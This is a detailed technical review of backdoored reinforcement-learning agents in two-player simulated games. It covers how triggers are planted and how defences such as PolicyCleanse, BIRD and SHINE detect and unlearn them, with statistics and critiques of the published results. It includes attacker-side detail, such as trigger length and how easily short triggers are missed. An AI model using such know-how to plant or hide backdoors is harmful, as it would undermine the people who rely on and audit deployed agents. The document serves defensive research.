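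It isn't clear whether these times cover one seed or several running in parallel. If they cover one, 25 ant searches of 2,000 iterations each would take about five days on a single machine, and seven humanoid searches about a day and a half. The searches don't depend on each other, so a defender with more machines could finish in a few hours. Stopping at the first success would also usually save time, except with clean agents, which always require every search.

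### False alarms over many seeds

Running more seeds also raises the chance of a false alarm. The same formula gives this chance if $p$ is replaced with $q$, the probability that one search on a clean agent wrongly finds a trigger. The table compares the two effects, assuming independent seeds. The detection columns use Guo and colleagues' lower bounds, and the false alarm columns use invented values of $q$.

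| Seeds | Backdoored ant caught ($p=11.6\%$) | Backdoored humanoid caught ($p=36.6\%$) | Clean agent flagged ($q=0.1\%$) | Clean agent flagged ($q=1\%$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 36.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 74.5% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 57.8% | 95.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| 25 | 95.4% | >99.9% | 2.5% | 22.2% |
| 60 | 99.9% | >99.9% | 5.8% | 45.3% |
| 500 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |

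Running more than 60 seeds catches almost no additional backdoored agents, but false alarms keep accumulating. At $q=1\%$, a defender who ran all 500 seeds would flag nearly every clean agent.

Guo and colleagues found no triggers in clean agents, so their $q$ may be zero or just small. Its upper limit depends on how many searches they ran. The paper describes 500 runs with different environment seeds, but doesn't make clear whether that means 500 per agent or 500 across all 50 clean agents in a game. If each agent went through all 500 seeds, there were 25,000 searches without a false alarm, and $q$ is unlikely to exceed 0.012%. A clean agent would then have at most a 0.3% chance of a false alarm over 25 seeds. If the 50 agents shared the 500 runs, $q$ could be as high as 0.6%, and the chance over 25 seeds could be as high as 14%.

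The observing phase may also have made the clean agents look better than they would in a fairer comparison, because most of them were feed-forward networks, which have no memory. Once the detector goes still, such an agent can keep doing badly only if the earlier moves left its body in a bad position. A clean LSTM could also keep doing badly because its internal state still reflects those moves. Only the clean Sumo agents were LSTMs, but the search found no triggers in them either, which is somewhat reassuring.

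A defender worried about false alarms could require two successful seeds. At 25 seeds and $q=1\%$, this reduces the false alarm rate from 22.2% to 2.6%. Detection stays above 99.9% for humanoids but drops from 95.4% to 80.4% for ants. The right cut-off depends on how often clean agents fail the test, so a defender would need some clean agents from the same game to set it properly.

### Comparing the found moves with the planted ones

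Guo and colleagues compared the pseudo-triggers with the attacker's triggers in several ways. They first tracked the suspect's total reward after each kind of trigger and found that it declined similarly. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search keeps only moves that are followed by a collapse, so the reward would fall whether or not those moves were related to the planted trigger.

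Comparing the movements themselves is more useful, since the detector gets no reward for resembling the attacker. Guo and colleagues plotted the last step of randomly chosen triggers and pseudo-triggers alongside ordinary moves. The pseudo-triggers looked quite different from ordinary moves in every game, and close to the real triggers in several. However, the last step is only a small part of a trigger, and a random sample of plots can't show how often the resemblance holds.

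They also used t-SNE, which plots data with many dimensions on a flat surface, placing similar points near each other. The pseudo-triggers separated clearly from ordinary moves in all four games. For humanoids, the pseudo-triggers clustered near the attacker's trigger. For ants, the attacker's trigger lay on the boundary between the ordinary moves and the pseudo-triggers. Guo and colleagues consider the ant game the hardest. A trigger close to normal movement may be harder to pick out, which could explain the difficulty, but t-SNE plots can distort the distances between groups, so the plot alone can't confirm this.

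The humanoid result is the best sign that the detector was reacting to the planted backdoor. Each agent had its own random trigger, and a search that only exploited clumsy footwork would have been unlikely to end up near it. The match is only approximate. Guo and colleagues point out that reconstructed triggers for image classifiers can also look quite different from the originals and still activate the backdoor, and they leave the recovery of identical triggers to future work. An approximate match is enough to detect a backdoor, but the inexactness matters more for repair, because the moves the search finds are used to train the response out of the agent.

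### Longer and shorter triggers

Finally, Guo and colleagues varied the attacker's trigger length from 10 to 50 steps without changing the detector's settings. The search worked across this range, and its TDSR was higher for longer triggers.

The detector did better against longer triggers even though they have more numbers to get right. In the humanoid games, it had only 10 steps in which to act, so it could reproduce at most a fifth of a 50-step trigger. Its better results suggest that the agents start to fail before the trigger is complete. Training on a longer trigger may teach the network to react to many different pieces of it, which would give the detector more ways to succeed.

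An attacker who wants to avoid detection might therefore prefer a short trigger, but in Wang and colleagues' tests on ants, short triggers reduced the victim's wins far less than long ones did. If that pattern holds for other agents, the triggers PolicyCleanse is most likely to miss also do the least damage.

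## Removing the backdoor by unlearning, and the role of the policy's memory

A successful search gives the defender recordings of games in which the agent collapses, which fine-tuning on normal games lacks. The defender corrects these recordings and trains the agent to copy the corrected versions. This is a form of unlearning, because it aims to remove one learned response and keep everything else. Guo, Li and Liu (2022), in *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, an early draft of the PolicyCleanse paper, give two reasons not to simply keep training the agent against the detector until it stops collapsing. First, the agents owe their skill to a strict regime of self-play, so training against the detector takes a lot of computation and makes them much worse against a normal opponent. Second, the training algorithm needs a value network, which people who release policies typically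 leave out.

### Correcting the recorded games

The repair in PolicyCleanse goes as follows:

1. The defender collects games in which a pseudo-trigger made the agent fail, with every state and action.
2. For each recorded action, the defender starts from the state in which the agent took it and searches for the action that leads to the highest later reward.
3. The defender replaces the recorded action with the better one.
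4. The agent plays against itself to produce a set of normal games.
5. The defender retrains the agent by behaviour cloning on the corrected and normal games together.

For an action at step $n$, the search in step 2 looks for

$$\hat a^{(n)}=\arg\max_{\hat a^{(n)}}\ \sum_{t=n}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(\hat s^{(t)},\hat a^{(t)}),\qquad \hat s^{(n)}=s^{(n)}.$$

The hats mark the corrected game, which starts from the recorded state $s^{(n)}$ and continues in the simulator. The value of an action therefore depends on the actions that follow it. If the agent immediately returned to its failing behaviour, even the best action at step $n$ might only delay the fall. Guo and colleagues optimise the actions with a policy gradient, a method that tries variations and shifts towards those that brought more reward.

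An example with invented figures shows what happens to a single step. A humanoid is at step 12, just after a ten-step pseudo-trigger. One of the 17 numbers in its action drives the right knee, and the recorded value is −0.3, which bends it. The humanoid earns 2 points at once, but it falls and receives −1000 thirty steps later. Counting time from this step and ignoring the small rewards in between, the recorded action is worth

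$$2-1000\times0.995^{30}\approx-858.$$

The search finds that a value of 0.2 keeps the leg straight. This gives no immediate reward, but the humanoid wins 60 steps later, for a discounted reward of $1000\times0.995^{60}\approx740$. The defender replaces −0.3 with 0.2 in the recording. If the cloning step uses squared error, a network that still outputs −0.3 adds $(-0.3-0.2)^2=0.25$ to the training loss for this joint. Training can reduce that error only by changing the network's output after the pseudo-trigger.

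Some steps are less informative. Once a humanoid is about to hit the ground, all its actions lead to roughly the same return, so the "best" one is close to arbitrary. The useful corrections probably come from the first moments after the trigger.

The search is also a lot of work, since 1,500 failing games of about 60 steps each would contain about 90,000 actions to correct. Guo and colleagues mention a shortcut: a defender who has a clean agent can show it each recorded state and copy its action. This is simplest with a feed-forward agent, since a clean LSTM would have to see the game from the beginning to build up its internal state. But a defender whose clean agent plays as well as the suspect could just use the clean agent, so the shortcut is mainly useful when the clean agent is weaker.

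### What the corrected games add to the training signal

Fine-tuning on normal games leaves the triggered response out of the training loss, so unlearning adds a second sum to cover it. Writing $s^{(0:t)}$ for everything the agent has observed up to step $t$, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{normal}}\sum_t \ell\!\left(\pi_\theta(s_i^{(0:t)}),a_i^{(t)}\right)+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{corrected}}\sum_t \ell\!\left(\pi_\theta(s_j^{(0:t)}),\hat a_j^{(t)}\right).$$

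The second sum penalises a network for collapsing after a pseudo-trigger. The normal games are still necessary because the agent could otherwise lose its ordinary skill while it learns the corrections.

The corrected games can be a small part of the mixture. Guo and colleagues collected 10,000 normal games for ants and 100,000 for each of the humanoid games, and they got their best results with up to about 1,000 pseudo-triggers for ants and about 1,500 for humanoids. If each pseudo-trigger supplies one corrected game, corrected games make up about 9% of the data for ants and 1.5% for humanoids.

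Planting the backdoor took a larger share of games with the trigger than removing it did. Guo and colleagues put the trigger into at least 20% of the training games, and when Wang and colleagues used 10% for ants, the triggered ant still won 44.2% of its games. The repair may need a smaller share because an attacker has to teach the network to tell two situations apart and behave in opposite ways, while the defender wants good play in both, which the normal games already encourage. The repair also took 20 epochs, compared with about 150 for planting the backdoor, although epochs over datasets of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

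### How well the repair works

Guo and colleagues compared unlearning with plain fine-tuning, giving both methods the same number of samples. Unlearning produced a win rate at least 3% higher in all four games. If both methods used the full 10,000 or 100,000 episodes, the fine-tuned agents trained on 10 or 100 times as many as the 1,000 in Wang and colleagues' original test. The fine-tuned agents' lower win rate supports the view that fine-tuning would benefit more from a different kind of episode than from additional normal ones.

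A margin of 3% is small, assuming it means percentage points, though it is the smallest of the four margins. The trigger lowered the win rate of Wang and colleagues' ants by about 26 points, so on those agents an extra 3 points would restore about 11% of the lost wins. Chance alone could produce a 3-point gap between two agents that each play 1,000 matches. Unlearning did better in all four games, which is more convincing, but that would still happen about one time in 16 if the two methods were equally good.

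Win rates against an opponent that performs the trigger can make a repair look better than it is. In the early draft, Guo and colleagues noticed that the repaired ant did better than a clean agent. They suggest that the opponent is biased towards trigger actions, to which the repaired ant has become resistant. The opponent also isn't running for its goal during the 25 steps it spends on the gesture. It is therefore fairer to compare the repaired ant with a clean agent facing the same gesturing opponent, since the roughly 50% win rate of clean agents against each other may be too low a baseline.

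To see how many pseudo-triggers the repair needs, Guo and colleagues repaired a randomly chosen backdoored agent with up to 3,000 of them and averaged the results over ten runs. In the humanoid games, 1,500 were enough for the best win rate. For ants, the results got worse beyond 1,000. They don't explain the decline, but the ants had only a tenth as many normal games to balance the corrections. With 3,000 pseudo-triggers, corrected games would make up 23% of an ant's data and 3% of a humanoid's. The humanoids' results might also get worse at 23%, which would mean that the limit is on the proportion of corrected games rather than their number. Repeating the ant experiment with 100,000 normal games would test this.

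Guo and colleagues report that the repair takes close to two hours per agent with parallel computing. A full detection run takes roughly six hours, and training a new agent from scratch takes far longer than the repair. The defender must be able to change the weights, so Chen and colleagues class the method as fine-tuning and instead replan the agent's actions during play.

### Training on pseudo-triggers, testing on the real trigger

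The defender trains the agent on pseudo-triggers, so the repair works on the attacker's real trigger only if the network responds to both in the same way.

Unlearning may not always work against a real attack, because the detector stands idle after its moves, whereas an opponent controlled by the attacker goes back to trying to win. If the defender uses the search recordings unchanged, the agent learns to recover against a motionless opponent. The normal games give it practice against an active opponent, but not right after a trigger.

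In the sample-size experiment, the opponent performed the attacker's real trigger. The repaired agents won significantly more games than before the repair, so the correction carried over to the real trigger at least in part. But the experiment used only one randomly chosen agent, so it can't show how often a search finds a trigger close enough to the real one.

The ant results suggest that closeness may not be the only thing that matters. In Guo and colleagues' plots, the ant's real trigger lies on the boundary between normal moves and pseudo-triggers, which could make repair easier. The agent learns to play well after both, and a network trained on both sides of the real trigger might well respond sensibly to it too. This would fit with ants needing fewer pseudo-triggers than humanoids, though the plots are too rough to confirm it.

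The main paper doesn't report how often the repaired agents beat opponents that never use the trigger, so the repair's effect on ordinary play is unknown, as it is for Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned agents. The comparison with fine-tuning covers only the fast-failing backdoor, not the variants that make the agent stand still or move at random.

Outside the laboratory, a defender can't test a repaired agent on the real trigger, because only the attacker knows it. The defender can instead run the search again on the repaired agent and add any new pseudo-triggers to the training data. The main paper doesn't report a second search. Even if one found no pseudo-triggers, the agent might still have a backdoor response that the search can't find.

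### Clearing the memory during play

Unlearning changes the weights, which hold the learned response to the trigger. A defender could instead try to erase an LSTM's memory of the current game, so that the agent forgets a trigger it has just seen. This would leave the weights unchanged, so the backdoor would still be there for the next trigger.

An LSTM stores most of its memory in a list of numbers called the cell state, $c_t$, which it updates at every step:

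$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is new content computed from the current observation and the previous output, $i_t$ controls how much of it to store, and $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory to keep. The symbol $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication. If $f_t$ stays at 0.99 for some cell, 37% of the old content is left after 100 steps. At 0.9, less than 1% is left after 50 steps. A reset immediately sets the whole cell state to zero, along with the output that the network passes to its next step.

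The closest experiment to this used a much simpler setting. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, trained an LSTM agent to cross a grid to a destination without falling into holes. The agent sees only the squares around it. If a coloured patch appears in view for a single step, the agent heads for a different destination chosen by the attacker, and keeps going there after the patch disappears.

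Yang and colleagues ran a clean agent and a backdoored one 350 times each with the patch and 350 times without it, and compared the internal states of their LSTMs. Some cells didn't react to the patch, and others reacted briefly and returned to normal. A few cells moved out of their normal range and stayed there, but only in the backdoored agent. When the researchers changed the values of such cells by hand during a run, the agent switched from one destination to the other but could still avoid holes. They saw something similar in other backdoored agents, and conjecture that an LSTM keeps long-term information in very few cells.

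The same memory cells sometimes changed without any intervention. On a large grid with no holes, they shifted partway through the walk, and the agent went to the attacker's destination although no patch had appeared. In another run, they shifted back after a real trigger, and the agent abandoned the attacker's destination. The backdoor can therefore switch off without any change to the weights, at least in this agent.

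Yang and colleagues propose a monitor that watches the internal states and resets them when they become abnormal, but they don't test it. They also expect some clean agents to need long-lasting cells of this kind, for instance to make a long U-turn out of a dead end, so a persistent shift would not prove that an agent has a backdoor.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report trying a reset on their simulated ants and humanoids, so we can only infer its value in these games. One practical advantage is that a reset doesn't require access to the weights. A defender could restart the policy mid-game and show it only the observations from then on.

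The main drawback of resetting the memory is that normal play also uses it. In training, the memory is normally empty only at the start of a game, so emptying it while the agent is moving might be enough to make the agent stumble. Changing only the few cells that hold the trigger would do less damage, but the defender would have to identify them, which requires access to the internal state and probably some triggered games for comparison.

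Memory resets are also hard to time. If a reset comes partway through the trigger, the agent still sees the rest of it, which may be enough to set off the backdoor again. Ten steps of movement were enough for PolicyCleanse's detector to make humanoids fail. If the defender cleared the memory every ten steps, a 25-step trigger would still contain at least one complete ten-step stretch between resets. Clearing it much more often would leave the agent with hardly any memory. A late reset doesn't help either, since a humanoid that is already falling will probably hit the ground whatever is in its memory. When the trigger is the opponent standing still, the opponent also controls how long it lasts.

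A feed-forward policy has no recurrent state to clear, so a reset would do nothing for it.

Anyone with a set of backdoored LSTM agents could fairly easily test whether resetting their memory helps. They would clear the memory just after the trigger ends and measure how many of the lost wins the agents recover. They would also clear it at the same point in games without a trigger, to measure how much the reset harms normal play.

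## BIRD and SHINE: defences for single agents carried over to two-player games

Unlike PolicyCleanse, most defences for trained policies started with a single agent, often one playing an Atari game with a small patch of pixels as the trigger. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also start with patches, then adapt their methods to triggers that consist of an opponent's movements. Both report good results in two-player games, although several of their assumptions make sense for a patch but fit an opponent less well.

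### From a patch to a series of moves

A patch changes what the agent sees without changing the game. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to the observation $s_t$, the agent acts on $s_t+\delta$, but the next state still depends on the true $s_t$. A defender can test a suspected patch by pasting it into a recorded image and checking whether the agent picks a different action.

An opponent's moves change the game, so the defender can't insert them into a recording and has to play them out and wait for the agent to fail. Guo and colleagues say detection is much harder than with a single agent because the interplay between the agents and their environment is too complex to model and analyse.

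The outcome of a two-player game is also less informative than a single agent's score. In Breakout, a trigger patch lowered the average score of Chen, Guo and colleagues' agents from 298 to 8. In You Shall Not Pass, the opponent's trigger lowered the agent's win rate from 52.8% to 16.5%, so losses rose from 47.2% to 83.5% of games, which is less than double. One loss is therefore very weak evidence of a trigger, and ordinary opponents also vary in how they play.

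A search for the trigger also has to choose many more numbers than a search for an image patch. PolicyCleanse's detector acts for 10 steps against a humanoid, with 17 numbers per step, or 170 in total. Against an ant, it acts for 40 steps with eight numbers each, or 320. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be $2^{170}\approx1.5\times10^{51}$ humanoid sequences and $2^{320}\approx2.1\times10^{96}$ ant sequences. By comparison, a two-valued patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 512 patterns and fits into 6,724 positions on the usual 84 × 84 Atari image, which gives about 3.4 million possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. These counts exaggerate the difference in difficulty, since backdoored agents also react to moves that only resemble the trigger, but there are still too many sequences to check every one.

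### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search altogether. They leave the weights alone and clean each observation before the policy sees it. The defender collects observations from a clean environment and works out in which directions they vary. An observation with $D$ numbers is a point in a $D$-dimensional space. After subtracting the average observation, let $u_1,\dots,u_D$ be perpendicular directions in that space, ordered from the most variation in the clean data to the least. The first $d$ directions span the safe subspace $E$. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), which reuses these definitions to build an attack, gives the projection onto $E$ as

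$$\text{Proj}_E=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_iu_i^\top .$$

Suppose an observation has three numbers and the third is always 0 in clean play. Then $E$ is the plane of the first two. If a trigger changes (0.4, −0.2, 0) to (0.4, −0.2, 0.9), projecting onto $E$ sets the third number back to 0, so the trigger never reaches the policy.

Bharti and colleagues prove that the protected policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return, even with triggers present, if the number of clean interactions is of order

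$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}.$$

Halving the permitted error $\epsilon$ quadruples this number, and raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 multiplies it by 16. In practice, far fewer interactions may be enough. In their Plan2Cleanse paper, Chen, Chin and colleagues say the defence needs 12,000 clean steps for Atari. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to software that controls mobile networks. It uses 2,048 clean states by default and reports full recovery with only eight.

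The proof needs several assumptions, which *ORAN-DEFEND* restates. The trigger must lie entirely in the directions perpendicular to $E$, and the triggered observations must stay bounded on average. The policy must also be Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most a constant $L$ times the change in its input. The last two assumptions limit the effect of estimation errors. An estimate of $E$ from limited data will be slightly off, so the projection leaves a small remnant of the trigger, but a small remnant can't change a Lipschitz policy's output much.

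A trigger made of ordinary game states breaks the first assumption. An opponent who stands still or bends an arm uses postures that other opponents also use, so the observations already lie in or near $E$ and the projection hardly changes them. The order and duration of the postures may be unusual, but the projection treats each observation separately. Opponents in clean humanoid games also move all their joints, so $E$ may cover nearly the whole space. The defender could keep fewer directions, but that would distort the agent's view of its real opponent. Even in Atari, Chen, Guo and colleagues found that the projection cut the score in clean Breakout games from 298 to 142, which they suspect happens because it distorts clean images.

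Other detectors examine the agent rather than cleaning its input. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), Vyas and colleagues look for abnormal neuron activity to detect triggers that fall within the normal range of observations. Yu and colleagues point out that this method detects backdoors but doesn't counter them. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Acharya and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability that an agent has a backdoor, based on how its policy evaluates observations. Chen, Chin and colleagues note that the classifier must be trained on labelled clean and backdoored agents, and they list both methods as defences against perturbation-based attacks only. For a two-player game, a defender would first have to train many backdoored agents, and the classifier could still miss a backdoor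 unlike any of them.

### BIRD: finding the trigger through the value network

Chen, Guo and colleagues start from how an attacker plants a patch backdoor. The attacker gives the agent a very high reward for taking the bad action when the patch is present. The value network learns from the same rewards, so it predicts a high return whenever it sees the patch. A defender with the policy, its value network and a clean environment can therefore look for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that makes the predicted return as high as possible:

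$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi}}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\Delta)\,Q_\pi(s+\Delta,a)\right].$$

Here $\rho^\pi$ is the distribution of states the agent visits, and $Q_\pi$ is the value network's prediction for an action. PolicyCleanse searches for something that lowers the agent's real reward, while BIRD searches for something that raises its expected reward.

The search penalises changes that affect many pixels or that scatter across the image, because attackers usually choose small, dense patches. To reduce noise further, BIRD draws each entry of $\Delta$ from a probability distribution instead of setting it directly. Each entry is $2p-1$, with $p$ drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\alpha+e$, so its average is

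$$\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+e}-1.$$

With $\alpha=1$, an $e$ of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged on average, and an $e$ of 2 lowers it by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network sets $e$ for each pixel in each state, so the restored trigger can move or change shape. BIRD trains this network by policy gradient, using the value network only to score the results. If training followed the value network's gradients, it might find changes that distort the value network's output without affecting the agent's actions.

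Next, the defender plays a number of games with $\Delta$ added at every step and the same number without it. If $\bar\eta$ is the average real reward and $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in reward, the test statistic is

$$\varphi=\frac{\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)-\bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}.$$

The defender declares the agent backdoored if $\varphi\le-0.9$. Chen, Guo and colleagues expect the search on a clean agent to return a change that improves play or makes little difference.

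### How BIRD repairs the policy

Retraining the agent with the restored trigger present did not reliably remove its response to the real one. In You Shall Not Pass, it raised the agent's win rate under the real trigger from 16.5% to only 29.5%. Chen, Guo and colleagues had found that the two triggers activate many of the same neurons even when they look different. BIRD therefore zeroes the weights of the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the restored trigger before retraining the whole network with PPO. With this reset, the win rate reached 46.7%. The team chose the number of neurons for each agent based on how it performed in the first few rounds of retraining.

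During retraining, BIRD also keeps the agent's behaviour in clean states close to what it was before. It does this by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the old and new action probabilities differ. The justification is an inequality for the expected return $\eta$:

$$|\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})|\le C\,\max_s\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

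The published inequality can't hold in general with a fixed $C$. In a one-step game where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, suppose the old policy picks each half the time. If the new policy picks the better action 55% of the time, the return rises by 0.05 and the KL divergence is about 0.005, so $C$ must be at least 10. If it picks that action 50.5% of the time, the return rises by 0.005 and the divergence is about 0.00005, so $C$ must be at least 100. The required $C$ grows without limit as the change in policy shrinks. A similar bound does hold with the square root of the KL divergence, so limiting the divergence is still reasonable, but it protects the agent's ordinary play less than the published inequality implies.

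### BIRD's results against BackdooRL

In the two-player games, $\Delta$ represents how the opponent's trigger action appears in the agent's observation. Chen, Guo and colleagues trained five backdoored agents for each game and played 1,000 games per test. The table gives the average win rates and the share of lost wins that BIRD and ordinary fine-tuning in the clean environment each restored.

| Game and body | Untriggered: before → after BIRD | Triggered: before → after BIRD | Restored by BIRD | Restored by fine-tuning |
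|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoid | 52.8% → 48.2% | 16.5% → 46.7% | 83% | 5% |
| Sumo, humanoid | 28.9% → 27.2% | 11.2% → 25.1% | 79% | 7% |
| Run to Goal, ant | 49.7% → 44.2% | 22.5% → 43.1% | 76% | −4% |

BIRD restores about four-fifths of the lost wins and lowers the win rate by 2 to 6 percentage points in games without the trigger. Fine-tuning restores almost none of the lost wins here, although it restored more than half for Wang and colleagues' ants and Sumo agent. The two teams fine-tuned different agents and may have used different procedures, so the poor result here doesn't show that fine-tuning always fails.

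Detection is less convincing. For each game, Chen, Guo and colleagues tested the five backdoored agents and five clean ones, and reported an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of backdoored agents caught, $FP$ the number of clean agents flagged, and $FN$ the number of backdoored agents missed. In You Shall Not Pass, BIRD scored 0.667. A detector that flagged all ten agents without examining them would catch five, raise five false alarms and also score $10/15$, or 0.667. Cleaner mixtures of right and wrong answers would give the same score, such as three backdoored agents caught and one clean agent flagged, but every mixture that fits includes at least one false alarm, if the score comes from a single test of the ten agents.

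The threshold of −0.9 also seems wrong for an evenly matched game. If reward is measured in wins, an agent with a win rate of 52.8% can lose at most 52.8 percentage points, so $\varphi$ could not fall below about −0.53, and the attacker's own trigger would lower it only to −0.36. Chen, Guo and colleagues do limit the threshold to agents whose reward is nearly optimal. Since BIRD flagged some agents in this game, they must have scaled the reward or set the threshold differently, but the main paper doesn't explain how.

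A bigger puzzle is why the search should work against BackdooRL at all. It relies on a value network that learned from the attacker's altered rewards, but Wang and colleagues planted their backdoor by behaviour cloning, which doesn't train a value network. The main paper doesn't explain where these agents' value network came from. If it came from ordinary training, the change that raises the predicted return most might make the opponent look as if it had fallen. A clean agent that always saw its opponent on the ground could play carelessly and lose, which would produce a false alarm.

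These problems affect detection more than repair. The repair evidently worked on the agents tested, even if the restored triggers were poor copies, because the neuron reset doesn't need a close match. A defender could skip detection and repair every agent, but the repaired agents would still perform worse in ordinary play, and the paper's main results don't include repairs of clean agents.

### SHINE: learning from games the agent has lost

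Yuan and colleagues drop the assumption of a clean environment. They argue that a policy's user often can't build one, since for a self-driving car that would mean simulating roads and traffic. Attackers could also compromise a simulator supplied by someone else, they add. Their defender starts with recordings of the agent, including some games that the attacker has already made it lose. This "postmortem" defence can't prevent the first attack, but it can use real examples of the trigger, which neither BIRD nor PolicyCleanse has.

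SHINE first uses an explanation method called EDGE to look for the time steps that decided each game. EDGE trains a separate model to predict a game's total reward from a weighted sum of contributions from its time steps. In lost games, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

It then looks for the parts of the observation that drove the agent's actions at those steps. A mask $m$ contains a 1 for each entry to keep and a 0 for each entry to blank out. SHINE searches for a mask that blanks out as much as possible while the agent still takes the same action, by maximising

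$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_m\big[\log\pi(a\mid s\odot m)\big]$$

with a penalty for keeping too many entries. For a patch, the average of the kept pixels is the restored trigger. In a two-player game, SHINE takes a continuous stretch of important steps from each recording and averages the kept entries across recordings. The result is a sequence of average states that indicates the opponent's trigger moves.

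Averaging suits the trigger in these tests, an opponent who stands still for a few steps, because it looks nearly the same at each step. If the trigger were a more varied series of movements, the average would blur it unless the stretches lined up exactly. The mask also explains an action using only the current observation, but an LSTM that is already failing may be acting on its memory of a trigger that ended earlier. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss policies with memory.

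### SHINE's repair and its guarantee

SHINE retrains the policy with PPO in the operating environment, where the trigger still appears occasionally. It limits the KL divergence from the old policy, both over all states and separately over those it classifies as clean because the restored trigger is absent. Its stated assumptions don't include access to the value network, so the defender would have to train one for PPO.

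Yuan and colleagues claim that the retrained agent will do at least as well as before in the operating environment, and that its return in clean games will change by only a bounded amount. The first claim follows from an older result about this type of training, which applies whether or not the restored trigger is correct, and would apply even without a trigger search. That result doesn't establish how large the improvement will be. The second claim uses the same inequality as BIRD, so it needs the same correction. The proof also limits the KL divergence in the worst clean state, while the algorithm limits only its average, so the algorithm could allow a large change in a few important states.

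Two-player games add another difficulty because the agent keeps failing after the trigger ends and the opponent moves normally again. If SHINE counts those steps as clean because it no longer detects the trigger, the KL limit would push the new policy to preserve the failing behaviour. The reported win rates show no sign of this problem, but it could matter for a backdoor that takes longer to work.

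### SHINE's results against BackdooRL

Yuan and colleagues tested the same three games with a standing-still trigger. The restored triggers closely matched the real ones, with F1 scores of 0.930 in You Shall Not Pass, 0.973 in Sumo and 0.981 in Run to Goal. The table compares SHINE with direct retraining, in which the agent continues training with PPO in the operating environment.

| Game and body | Clean environment: before → after SHINE | Operating environment: before → after SHINE | Restored by SHINE | Restored by direct retraining |
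|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoid | 49.8% → 49.5% | 17.9% → 48.2% | 95% | 31% |
| Sumo, humanoid | 29.3% → 33.5% | 10.4% → 32.4% | 116% | 70% |
| Run to Goal, ant | 52.0% → 52.9% | 16.2% → 52.4% | 101% | 60% |

A share above 100% means the repaired agent wins more often in the operating environment than the backdoored agent did in clean games. The extra wins in Sumo probably come from better general play, since the backdoored wrestler's win rate before repair was well below a clean wrestler's 35.8%.

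Direct retraining recovers a good part of the performance lost to the backdoor, because the agent encounters the trigger during training and gets a low reward for failing. But it made the agents worse in clean games, lowering their win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 49.8% to 38.4%. SHINE's main advantage over direct retraining may therefore be that it removes the backdoor while preserving performance in clean games.

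Yuan and colleagues recommend applying SHINE to any agent, since it doesn't determine whether an agent has a backdoor. When they tested it on clean agents in the three two-player games, no agent's win rate fell by more than 0.7 percentage points. This approach avoids the false alarm problem, but it means running the full procedure on agents that don't need it. Finding the trigger took 12 hours on average and retraining took another five, on a single Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card.

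A defender can repair an agent with fairly few recorded attacks. In Pong, the repaired agent scored 0.698 with 20 lost and 180 won games, compared with 0.728 with 100 lost and 900 won. The defender also needs some clean states. When the attacker showed the trigger at every step in Breakout, the repaired agent's clean score was 20.4 instead of 25.4. Yuan and colleagues ran these checks only in Atari, so they don't show how many lost games a defender would need against a humanoid, where many losses have nothing to do with the trigger.

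SHINE restores more lost wins than BIRD in all three games, but the two papers tested different agents, and SHINE had access to examples of the real trigger. Neither paper compares its method with PolicyCleanse, the one earlier defence designed for these games. Both teams explain that PolicyCleanse was still a preprint with no public code.

Some of SHINE's error margins are also surprisingly small. Yuan and colleagues measure each win rate over 1,000 games and report the spread over three repeats. For an agent that wins about half its games, chance alone gives such a win rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, but the reported spreads for clean agents before retraining are only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The repeats may have reused the same starting positions, in which case the margins understate the uncertainty.

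### Attempts to reproduce the results

Wenbo Guo and Dawn Song co-authored BackdooRL, BIRD and SHINE, so independent tests matter here. In 2026, Chen, Chin and colleagues tried to use SHINE as a baseline for Atari. They ran its official code and exchanged several emails with its first author about the settings, but they could not reach the published performance, so they left SHINE out of their comparison. They don't report the scores they obtained, so readers can't tell whether SHINE failed completely or only did somewhat worse.

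Chen, Chin and colleagues had more success with BIRD. In Pong, their triggered agent scored 0.03 without a defence and 0.96 after BIRD's repair, close to the untriggered agent's 1.00. In Breakout, BIRD raised the score from 16.3 to 19.9, about halfway to the untriggered agent's 22.9. These results support using BIRD's repair against patch triggers, but they didn't test BIRD in the two-player games.

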